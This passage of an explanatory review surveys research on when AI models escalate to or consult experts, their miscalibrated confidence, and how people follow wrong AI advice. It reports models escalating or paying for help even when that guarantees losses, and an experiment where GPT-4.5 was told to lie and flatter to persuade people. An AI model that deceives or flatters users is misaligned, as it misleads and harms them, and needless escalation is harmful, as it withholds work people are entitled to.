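| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. The lines are approximate, because several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

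Model size didn't predict the threshold for escalating. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated far less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. If a hospital upgraded from nano to mini without changing its prompt, its system would go from acting as if a mistake were 11 times as bad as a consultation to acting as if it were about twice as bad.

The researchers then removed the signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. If a model escalated 30% of a group of cases without the signal, for instance, they looked up the accuracy at which it had escalated 30% with the signal and used that as its estimate. Models were overconfident by this measure in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a group of cases (66%). Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy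 of 78%, but the estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments.

This method estimates a model's confidence from its behaviour. If removing the signal made a model escalate less often for some other reason, such as the lack of a percentage drawing attention to possible error, that would also look like overconfidence. Asking the models directly for their confidence would have been a useful check.

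### Stating the costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

A natural remedy is to tell the model the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and also tried giving them more room to reason before answering. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated cases with an accuracy below 75% and acted on the rest:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
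|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

GPT-5-mini's rise from 64.7% to 87.1% overstates the improvement in its judgement, because without the costs it could not know which threshold the researchers would apply. Comparing the two rows that state the costs is fairer. Between them, extended reasoning raised the share of correct decisions by about 15 percentage points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Without it, Qwen barely used the cost information. Even in its best condition, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly in about one case in eight.

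Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, worked much better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to take the accuracy from the signal, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. After this training, 98.3% to 100% of its decisions were correct on every task, including the film task, which the researchers had left out of the training. Mistakes in these tests cost from 2 to 50 times as much as an escalation.

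Without the signal, the figure dropped to about 84%. The model was following the same steps, but with an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. A guess in that range is good enough for most of the cost ratios in the test. When mistakes cost twice as much as escalating, the threshold for acting is 50%, so any such guess leads the model to act. When they cost eight times as much or more, the threshold is at least 87.5%, so it always escalates. The threshold falls within the range of the guesses only at a ratio of four, and there the model was right 48% to 68% of the time. Someone who assumed 80% accuracy for every case, without reading any of them, would have made much the same decisions, so the 84% doesn't show that the model could judge when to escalate.

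The near-perfect score therefore shows that the model can learn to apply the formula to a probability in the prompt. It doesn't show that the model can estimate the probability, which is the harder part for the hospital. Shaikh shows mathematically that if a system uses the right threshold, its average extra loss is at most the loss from a mistake multiplied by the average error in its estimated probabilities, so better estimates help more than a more sophisticated decision rule. In Shaikh's simulation, making 30% of the small model's failures look like successes lowered the system's accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also escalated less often because it treated the disguised failures as successes.

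### Paying for help that can't be worth it

Models can also escalate badly when the prompt contains all the relevant numbers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions, which they could either answer or pass to an expert. A correct answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the penalties for consulting, which were a fixed deduction and a deduction for waiting. When the waiting deduction was 1.5 points, consulting left the model with at most −0.5 points even if the expert was right, while answering wrongly left it with 0. Consulting was therefore a mistake whatever the model's chance of answering correctly, but the models still did it in 20.8% to 94.1% of those trials.

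All seven models asked for help more often on questions where they were less confident. But the expert's stated accuracy had little effect on how often they asked. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have made them ask 42 to 72 percentage points more often. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

The models could read and compare the numbers. In a separate test without any questions to answer, they picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when given both accuracies and the cost, they chose the better option only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, in a test where always giving the same answer would score 50%. When the prompt also gave the expected score of each option, they chose the better one 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. Their main difficulty seems to have been combining the numbers. The models' reasoning mode was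 turned off in the study by You and colleagues, and since reasoning helped in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, it might well have helped here.

Some newer and larger models still have the problem. You et al. ran a simpler version with 46 models, including recent ones from OpenAI. At the highest waiting charge, 16 models clearly asked more than half the time, another 12 clearly asked more than 5% of the time, and the other 18 did not clearly exceed 5%. The models answered in different formats, and some answered only 100 questions per charge level, so the results are better evidence that models vary than of how they rank.

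Pathak and Krishna found the same insensitivity to cost in six open models that can process images. As the price of asking the robot's human helper a question rose from 1 to 10, the models should have stopped asking once it passed a break-even point, which was about 5 for the two models studied most closely. Three of the six asked every time at every price, and one seldom asked even at low prices. Without help, the four models with enough data did no better than always guessing the most common cause, but after one question they were right 70% to 81% of the time, close to the 80% reliability of the scripted "person" who answered.

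A hospital could avoid much of this by having ordinary software apply the formula instead of letting the model decide. You et al. tested this with eight models that could consult a larger one on trivia questions. They kept all the answers fixed and changed only the rule for choosing between them. The software earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. It did just as well using each model's average accuracy as using the model's confidence on the particular question. The equivalent for a hospital would be to measure the model's accuracy once on past patients. Judging each case separately could work better if the confidence estimates were better.

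Fine-tuning cut the avoidable losses of three models by 59% to 87%, but made their decisions less consistent. You et al. tested consistency with sets of cases in which they varied the expert's accuracy and the cost of consulting together, so that the expected score from consulting and the right decision stayed the same within each set. The models gave mixed decisions in 5% to 10% of these sets before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards.

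*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a similar external rule to content moderation. A second, trained model estimates the chance that the language model's decision about a post is right, and the system sends the post to one of the platform's human reviewers if the estimate is below a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold using past data, weighing the cost of a missed error against the cost of the reviewers' time at their hourly wage.

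### Relying on an imperfect partner over several steps

These experiments treat each case separately, but an assistant that works with the same cardiologist for months also learns from each case how far to rely on them. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios of this kind, covering 23 kinds of joint work. In each, the model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner. Depending on the scenario, it can rely on the partner, check their work, help them improve or do without them. The prompt gives every probability and cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each stage, taking into account the value of what the model would learn for later decisions.

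In one scenario, the model has three jobs to assign. It can delegate each job to a partner, or pay for a backup that guarantees success but reveals nothing about the partner. The first and third jobs are of the same type, and there is a 70% chance that the partner is good at that type of work. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a poor one 30%. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's ability. If the partner succeeded at the first job, the chance of success at the third is 73.5%. Failure at the third job would cost 12, so delegating it has an expected cost of 3.18, which is less than the 3.50 for the backup. If the partner failed at the first job, the chance of success at the third is 51% and delegating has an expected cost of 5.88, so the model should pay for the backup. The second job is of a different type, and its result should not affect this choice.

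OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% (Qwen3.8 27B) to 81.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). This measure is strict, because a single mistake fails the whole scenario. Formatting problems also lowered scores, especially for Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because a scenario ended if the researchers' software couldn't read an answer.

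One common mistake was buying tests that cost more than they were expected to save. In a scenario about an archive team, the model could pay 0.30 to test a junior source before relying on it. The test would reduce expected later costs by only 0.046, so buying it wasted about 0.25. Every model except Sol bought it. Across the 32 scenarios where no available test was worth buying, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 26 times, while Sol never did.

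Of the 108 unnecessary tests that the seven models bought, 61 had no value because no possible result would have changed the decision. For example, if the hospital is going to use the cardiologist whatever another trial of the risk score shows, the trial can't improve that decision, even if it gives a more precise estimate of the score's accuracy.

The same models could overlook information that was cheaper to get. In 15 scenarios, it was worth accepting a slightly higher cost on the first job to learn how well a particular partner worked, but Sonnet did so only once. In counterparts to seven of these scenarios, Sonnet could buy similar information through an explicit audit, and it did so every time. Sonnet would evidently pay for information about a partner, but it seldom took into account that assigning work also provides some. A hospital therefore couldn't judge how well calibrated an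 assistant's trust was from how often the assistant asked for checks.

Chu and Huang also did part of the calculation for the models. In 24 scenarios, they added to the prompt the exact probability that the partner was in each possible state, such as good at one type of job and poor at another. This helped only slightly. In 396 cases, a model gave a valid answer both with and without the probabilities after the same sequence of events. Adding the probabilities turned 18 wrong decisions into right ones and 10 right decisions into wrong ones. GPT-6 Luna, for example, corrected four mistakes and made three new ones. Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per model, so some of these changes may be random.

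Most of the decisions were already right, which left limited room for improvement. And the models still had to combine the probabilities with the costs and plan ahead. This is consistent with the finding by You and colleagues that models chose well mainly when the prompt gave them the expected score of each option.

The benchmark doesn't test whether models treat human and AI partners differently. In the job scenario, the prompt calls the other party only "the partner", and Chu and Huang report no comparison in which the same partner appears once as a person and once as an AI. Sol did well, but it might still check a cardiologist's judgment less readily than an equally reliable risk score. The scenarios could be used to test this, because the best choice follows from the stated probabilities and costs and would be the same under either label.

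## How people respond when the recommendation is wrong

If the hospital's assistant recommends the weaker predictor, patients come to harm only when somebody acts on the recommendation. Suppose again that the cardiologist is right about 90% of patients and the risk score about 50%, and that the doctor in charge would have relied on the cardiologist if there had been no assistant. Then

extra errors = accuracy gap × P(assistant names the weaker source) × P(doctor follows)

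The accuracy gap is 40 percentage points. When the human was stronger, the smaller 2024 models bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time. If the doctor follows 80% of these recommendations, which is only an illustrative figure, the result is

0.40 × 0.68 × 0.80 ≈ 0.22

or about 22 extra wrong diagnoses per 100 patients, on top of the cardiologist's own 10. The smaller 2026 models made the same mistake about 7% of the time, which brings the number of extra errors down to about 2.

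These figures depend heavily on what the doctor would have done without the assistant. The next table gives the change in correct diagnoses per 100 patients for three doctors, each of whom follows 80% of all recommendations, good or bad:

| Without the assistant, the doctor would have used | Smaller 2024 model | Smaller 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| The cardiologist | −22 | −2 |
| Whichever source a coin toss picked | −6 | +14 |
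| The risk score | +10 | +30 |

The 2026 model slightly harms the doctor who would have chosen correctly anyway and helps the other two a good deal. A hospital therefore has to know how its doctors choose without an assistant to judge whether the assistant is dangerous.

The formula also assumes its three factors are unrelated, which is probably wrong. A model is most likely to misread two track records when they are close, which is usually when the gap in accuracy is small. With a gap of five percentage points, even an assistant that always recommended the weaker source would cause only 4 extra errors per 100 patients.

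The last factor is the chance that the doctor follows a wrong recommendation. If people can tell good advice from bad, this could be well below the chance that they follow recommendations in general. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which an AI gives people an answer rather than telling them whose answer to use. A doctor might find "use the risk score" easier to check than a diagnosis, because the track records are available, but might not bother to look at them.

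### Learning from feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people stop following an assistant that keeps getting things wrong. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that students did no better than guessing, getting about half of them right.

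Participants then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

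These are the shares who switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (203 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (203 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

(The 203 students in the third experiment are those who had conversations, across both feedback groups.)

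In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and the assistant was right half the time. The third experiment was a harder test of the assistant's influence because the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

The 67% who gave in had been almost sure of a correct answer and gave it up because an assistant with a perfect record argued against it, so the figure doesn't measure sensible trust in a good assistant. When participants knew the assistant had been wrong four times, only 21% gave in. Without feedback, 48% gave in to the assistant that had always been wrong and 38% to the one that had always been right, a difference small enough to be chance.

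Feedback seems to both help and mislead people. It protected them from the bad assistant, but people who had watched the good assistant succeed were more likely to follow its first mistake than people who had received no feedback (67% against 38%). This matters for the 2026 models because an assistant that names the wrong source 7% of the time has about a 75% chance of getting its first four recommendations right, so most doctors would still trust it when it made its first mistake.

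That doesn't necessarily make the better assistant more dangerous. An assistant with a 7% error rate that 67% of doctors follow leads to about 2 extra errors per 100 patients, while one with a 68% error rate that 21% follow leads to about 6. The comparison is rough because Jones and colleagues' bad assistant was always wrong, but it suggests that a low error rate can help more than users' caution.

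Doctors in a hospital would also get much poorer feedback than the students did. The students learned whether the assistant's answer was right. A doctor who follows a bad recommendation to use the risk score learns only whether the diagnosis was right, which it will be half the time. After four bad recommendations in a row, there is a 69% chance that at least two of the diagnoses will be correct. The doctor could learn more by also looking up the cardiologist's predictions for the same patients, but someone would have to record and compare both sets of predictions.

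People may also know more about an assistant's record than their choices show. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, participants who got no feedback rated, on a seven-point scale, how often the assistant had been wrong. The assistant that was never right got 4.0 and the one that was always right got 3.0. The difference was statistically significant, yet people switched to the two assistants' answers equally often. A hospital whose doctors report doubts about an assistant therefore can't conclude that they act on those doubts.

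### Confidence, conversation and hints

People's own knowledge protects them somewhat, mostly when they are sure of it. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments, leaving out those in which the assistant's record could have influenced the result. Among participants who started with the right answer, a language model persuaded about 82% of those who were 50% confident to abandon it, and about 60% of those who were 90% confident. The model was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, by about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence and 17 points at 90%. So people who know little about a question can barely tell good arguments from bad ones, and they are presumably the people most likely to ask.

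Wrong advice also persuades far fewer people when it comes without an argument or a chance to reply. Another 217 students in the third experiment saw only a single line stating the supposedly correct answer, and 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. With feedback, 25% switched when the single-line advice had a perfect record and 6% when it had a very poor one. The models in the betting experiment gave only the name of a source, which is closer to the single line than to the conversation. Doctors would probably accept more of a hospital assistant's mistakes if it also explained its choice and answered their objections.

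The experiments are good evidence that feedback changes behaviour, because the researchers assigned feedback at random in the third experiment and found the same pattern as in the first two. They are weaker evidence about how often an ordinary assistant would mislead people. The assistant in these experiments had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, and it made false statements in nearly every conversation where it had to defend a wrong answer. It also flattered people, and flattery was associated with greater success even after the researchers adjusted for how much the participant had disagreed. An assistant that has simply misread a track record might argue less skilfully, or concede when the doctor points out the mistake. GPT-4.5 did sometimes concede, nearly always when defending a wrong answer.

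The participants also had more reason to be careless than a doctor would. Most were students earning course credit, nothing depended on their answers, and they weren't allowed to look anything up.

### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a language model, this time GPT-5, with human advisers. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the figures were 83% for the model and 50% for the human.

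The difference here may come from the advisers' arguments, although it looks like algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues changed only the label, but these two advisers wrote very differently. The model's messages were about four times as long and used mathematics far more often. Participants were told only that they would talk to "an advisor", though 94% of those who talked to the model worked out what it was.

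The human advisers were also other participants recruited online, rather than experts such as cardiologists. They had struggled with the same questions, and they argued for an answer the researchers had assigned at random. About half the time, it was the opposite of their own first answer. An expert defending an honest opinion might well have beaten the model.

A good record helped only the model. In the fifth conversation, 90% of participants switched to the model's answer if it had been right every time before, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which could easily be the same. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's, since a mixed record reduced switching much more for the model than for the human. But Jones and colleagues point out that participants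 may also have given a human little credit for a correct answer the human couldn't explain.

Participants resisted bad advice more often when it came from a human than when it came from the model. In the last conversation, human advisers persuaded 65% of participants when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The model persuaded 78% and 63%, so it convinced people of something false about as often as humans convinced them of something true. The gap between true and false advice was 32 percentage points for humans and 15 for the model, but that difference could be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that people are worse at catching a machine's mistakes.

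### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

The chain counts only patients for whom the doctor would otherwise have used the better source. But without an assistant, the doctor might have admitted to being unsure and ordered another test. Bad advice can cause errors in those cases too, by making the doctor feel ready to decide.

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, study something close to this, which they call "cognitive surrender". In ETV Bharat's *Less Accurate, More Confident* (2026), Nave distinguishes it from using a calculator, which does one task while the person keeps control of the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it as their own without noticing.

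Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI gave accurate answers. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people in their experiments who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate and more confident, even when they were paid for accuracy or put under time pressure. ETV Bharat reports that people accepted the wrong answers 80% of the time. That happens to match the illustrative figure in the chain, but it comes from people looking for an answer to a question, so it is no better than a guess at how doctors would treat a recommendation about sources. Because the researchers decided when the AI would be wrong, the experiments can't show how often people would otherwise get a wrong answer.

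Marcoccia and colleagues added the option to decline any question. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always answer incorrectly. Some participants could also ask the model.

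In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. A repeat with prepared answers found rates of 44% and 3%. Across the groups who weren't paid for accuracy, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2% right. Average confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

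Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. In the paid groups, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. The results of the third study, in which a reminder of these rules appeared with every question, show where the errors came from:

| Group | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
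| AI, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

In the unpaid groups, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points correspond to a drop in declined questions, and about 17 to a drop in correct answers. Most of the increase therefore reflects people being less willing to admit that they didn't know. A formula that counted only lost correct answers would leave out nearly two-thirds of the new errors.

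Payment helped a little. When money was at stake, people with AI asked for its advice less often (4.5 times out of 6, down from 5.3), declined a few more questions and got a few more right. On these averages, a paid participant would still have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it, and the pattern was similar.

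### How unreasonable the participants were

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that, because they got no feedback and chatbots answer many questions about films correctly. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of these six right. Someone who expected the AI to be right 75% of the time, and would otherwise have guessed, had good reason to take its answer.

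Their reported confidence supports this reading. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI were 74% confident on average, so answering nearly everything was sensible given what they believed, but they were overconfident. Paid participants without AI were only 38% confident on average and still answered about 79% of the questions.

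The experiments are therefore strong evidence that an AI's answer can make people feel they know something they don't. They don't show how often this misleads people in ordinary use, where the AI is usually right and the extra answers would often be correct. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether good advice reduces "I don't know" answers as much. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, according to IBM's *Bad AI advice may turn doubt into false confidence*, in which Capraro says the participants seemed to be outsourcing their judgement altogether rather than taking a second opinion. But the stakes were tiny, and a doctor responsible for a patient might not do so as readily.

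### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a doctor who weighs the advice carefully can end up too confident. Suppose a cardiologist suspects heart disease because of a blood test, and an AI that has read the same test agrees. The agreement adds little new evidence, but it feels like a second opinion. Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mistake can make a person less accurate with an informative AI than without one. This happens when the harm from misusing the AI's information outweighs the value of what is new in it.

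Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), largely the same group of researchers at MIT and Northwestern University, developed the idea in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They picture evidence as a collection of separate cues, each equally informative. A simple example shows how the double counting works. Suppose the cardiologist has 20 cues and the AI has 10, of which 9 are among the cardiologist's 20. Accuracy then depends on how much weight each cue gets in the final decision, and it rises with

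(sum of the weights) ÷ √(sum of the squared weights)

Working alone, the cardiologist gives 20 cues a weight of 1 each, so the result is 20 ÷ √20 ≈ 4.47. Adding only the AI's one new cue would be ideal, and gives 21 ÷ √21 ≈ 4.58. A cardiologist who treats the AI as independent counts the 9 shared cues twice and the other 12 once. The weights add up to 30 and their squares to 48, so the result is 30 ÷ √48 ≈ 4.33, which is lower than without the AI.

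If the cardiologist alone is right about 90% of patients, these figures imply 90.5% accuracy with ideal use of the AI and 89.3% with double counting. Double counting therefore leads to about 0.7 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients than if the cardiologist had worked alone, even though the AI provides information the cardiologist lacks. This loss is small compared with the 22 in the first example, because the double counting distorts a decision that still rests on mostly good evidence.

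Kong and colleagues work out exactly when a person who neglects the overlap does worse with the AI. Let λ be the share of the AI's cues that the person already has (0.9 in the example), and let β be the person's trust, meaning the factor by which they multiply the AI's evidence (1 in the example). The AI does harm when both

λ > 1 − β/2

and

AI's evidence ÷ person's evidence < (β + 2λ − 2) ÷ β

With β = 1 and λ = 0.9, the right-hand side of the second condition is 0.8. The AI in the example has half as much evidence as the cardiologist, so it does harm. With the same overlap, it would need 80% as much evidence as the cardiologist to avoid doing harm.

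Distrust can help here. If the cardiologist gave the AI's evidence only a quarter of its weight, the second threshold would fall to 0.2 and the same AI would help a little. But that cardiologist would also lose most of the benefit of a much better AI. Kong and colleagues therefore warn against training people to trust an AI fully, since the best level of trust depends on how good the AI is and how much it repeats what the person already knows.

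### What people did with a good assistant

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered each question and rated their confidence, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

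AI help raised the workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%, but they gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. When GPT-4o disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right would have switched 92% of the time and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, so the combination didn't achieve complementarity, which means higher accuracy than either the workers or GPT-4o could reach alone.

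With Llama, the same rule would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The rule used only the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question, while the workers could also read what Llama had written. Kong and colleagues think the workers were judging Llama's reasoning. If so, people can catch some wrong advice when it comes with an explanation they can follow.

The data don't show that double counting did any harm. Kong and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with the workers' own. Given how little the workers trusted the AI, the overlap would have to exceed 86% before the AI could make them less accurate. The results also show that the workers didn't ignore the overlap completely, but not how well they allowed for it.

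Doctors may be more exposed, because they and the AI often look at the same scan or test. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and his colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and failed to account for the overlap between its information and their own. Kong and colleagues say their estimates come from one group of online workers and may not apply to medicine or hiring.

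The people in the two experiments may have behaved quite similarly, even though Kong and colleagues' workers trusted AI too little and Marcoccia and colleagues' participants trusted it too much. Switching to an AI's answer in 70% of disagreements is too cautious with GPT-4o, which was right 88% of the time, but would be far too trusting with a model that was nearly always wrong. Neither group knew how accurate its AI was. The workers also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more inclined to stick to their own.

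When the hospital chooses between predictors, the doctor and the assistant could have nearly the same information. If both have read the same two track records, the assistant's recommendation adds no evidence about which predictor is better. In an interview reported by Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Bennouna compares this kind of agreement to an echo chamber, in which the AI strengthens a belief without adding any proof. A doctor who already leaned towards the risk score would have no more reason to use it after the assistant recommended it. If the doctor and the assistant disagreed, the doctor could settle the matter by counting the correct predictions again.

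## When recommendations help or harm: pooled evidence and medicine

A doctor gains nothing from an assistant that has read only the same two track records the doctor has. Advice based on an AI's own reading of a scan or a patient's notes usually contains something new, so in principle the doctor and the AI can do better together than either would alone. Researchers have now run enough experiments to show how often they do.

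### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, with an AI, and how well the AI did it alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the statistic d corrected for small samples.

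This average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when the people were stronger (g = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did several tasks with help from an AI that was always 73% accurate. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. If the people's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews, which means the bird group achieved most of its possible gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to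 trust themselves.

Part of the contrast arises because each combination is compared with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If people are stronger than the AI, any improvement on their own score counts as success. If the AI is stronger, they must first improve enough to match it. Compared with people working alone, the AI helped more when it was the stronger of the two (g = 0.74).

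People who predict better than an algorithm still tend to gain from seeing its prediction if they keep the final say, which is fairly good news for a hospital whose cardiologist is the better predictor. The greater danger is an assistant that replaces the cardiologist with the score, because the cardiologist can then no longer overrule it. The pooled experiments contain little evidence about that kind of delegation. Only three of them divided the work between person and AI in advance, and their average result (g = 0.22) could be due to chance. The finding also doesn't mean that every weak algorithm helps. A score that is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question may add nothing.

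The results varied widely between experiments. Few experiments could have used a modern chatbot, because the literature search ended in mid-2023. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reply that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. Of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, only 10 included conditions with feedback, in which participants learned the correct answers. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice. Human–AI combinations did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone in studies with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse in studies without it (g = −0.17), though either effect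 could be zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

An explanation plausibly helps mainly people who can later find out whether it was right, but none of the pooled studies assigned feedback at random, and only 24 of the 370 results came from studies with both feedback and explanations. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, which did assign it at random, feedback protected people from a bad assistant but made them more likely to follow a good one the first time it was wrong.

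### Good advice that people didn't use

Medical trials have found the same shortfall when the AI outperforms the doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors up to six difficult written cases based on real patients. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median scores were not clearly different, at 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

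The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better. It adds that nobody tested why the doctors failed to benefit from such a capable model. They may have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked poor questions. Of the 50 doctors, 29 had never used a language model or did so less than once a month, while the researchers had refined their own prompt before running GPT-4 alone. GPT-4's 92% comes from only three runs through the six cases, and doctors had already selected and summarised the facts in each case. GPT-4 was probably the better predictor on these summaries, but this doesn't show that it is better at examining a patient.

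*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, by the same group, tested 92 doctors' decisions about treatment and further care in five cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Both trials used GPT-4, so a better model can't explain why only the second found a benefit. This may be because a treatment plan has many parts, and a doctor can add a good suggestion without removing anything else. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that combining people and AI worked better on tasks that involved creating something than on choices between fixed options.

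Designing the model for joint work may help with diagnosis too. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through cases with a doctor. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with it than with conventional references, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also describes a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely, and studies that found no benefit may have gone unpublished.

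Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with radiologists used an older kind of AI that estimated the probability of various conditions from a chest X-ray. It was more accurate than most of the 180 radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Confident predictions tended to help, and uncertain ones tended to do harm. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a hospital would usually do better to give each case either to the radiologist or to the AI than to have the radiologist use the AI's prediction. The hospital assistant has to make the same choice, and it can choose well only if it can tell which of the two is the better predictor.

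People without medical training can lose even more of a model's accuracy when they consult it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. People often left out important details, so the advice they got could be worse than the model's solo score implied, and they didn't always recognise a correct suggestion.

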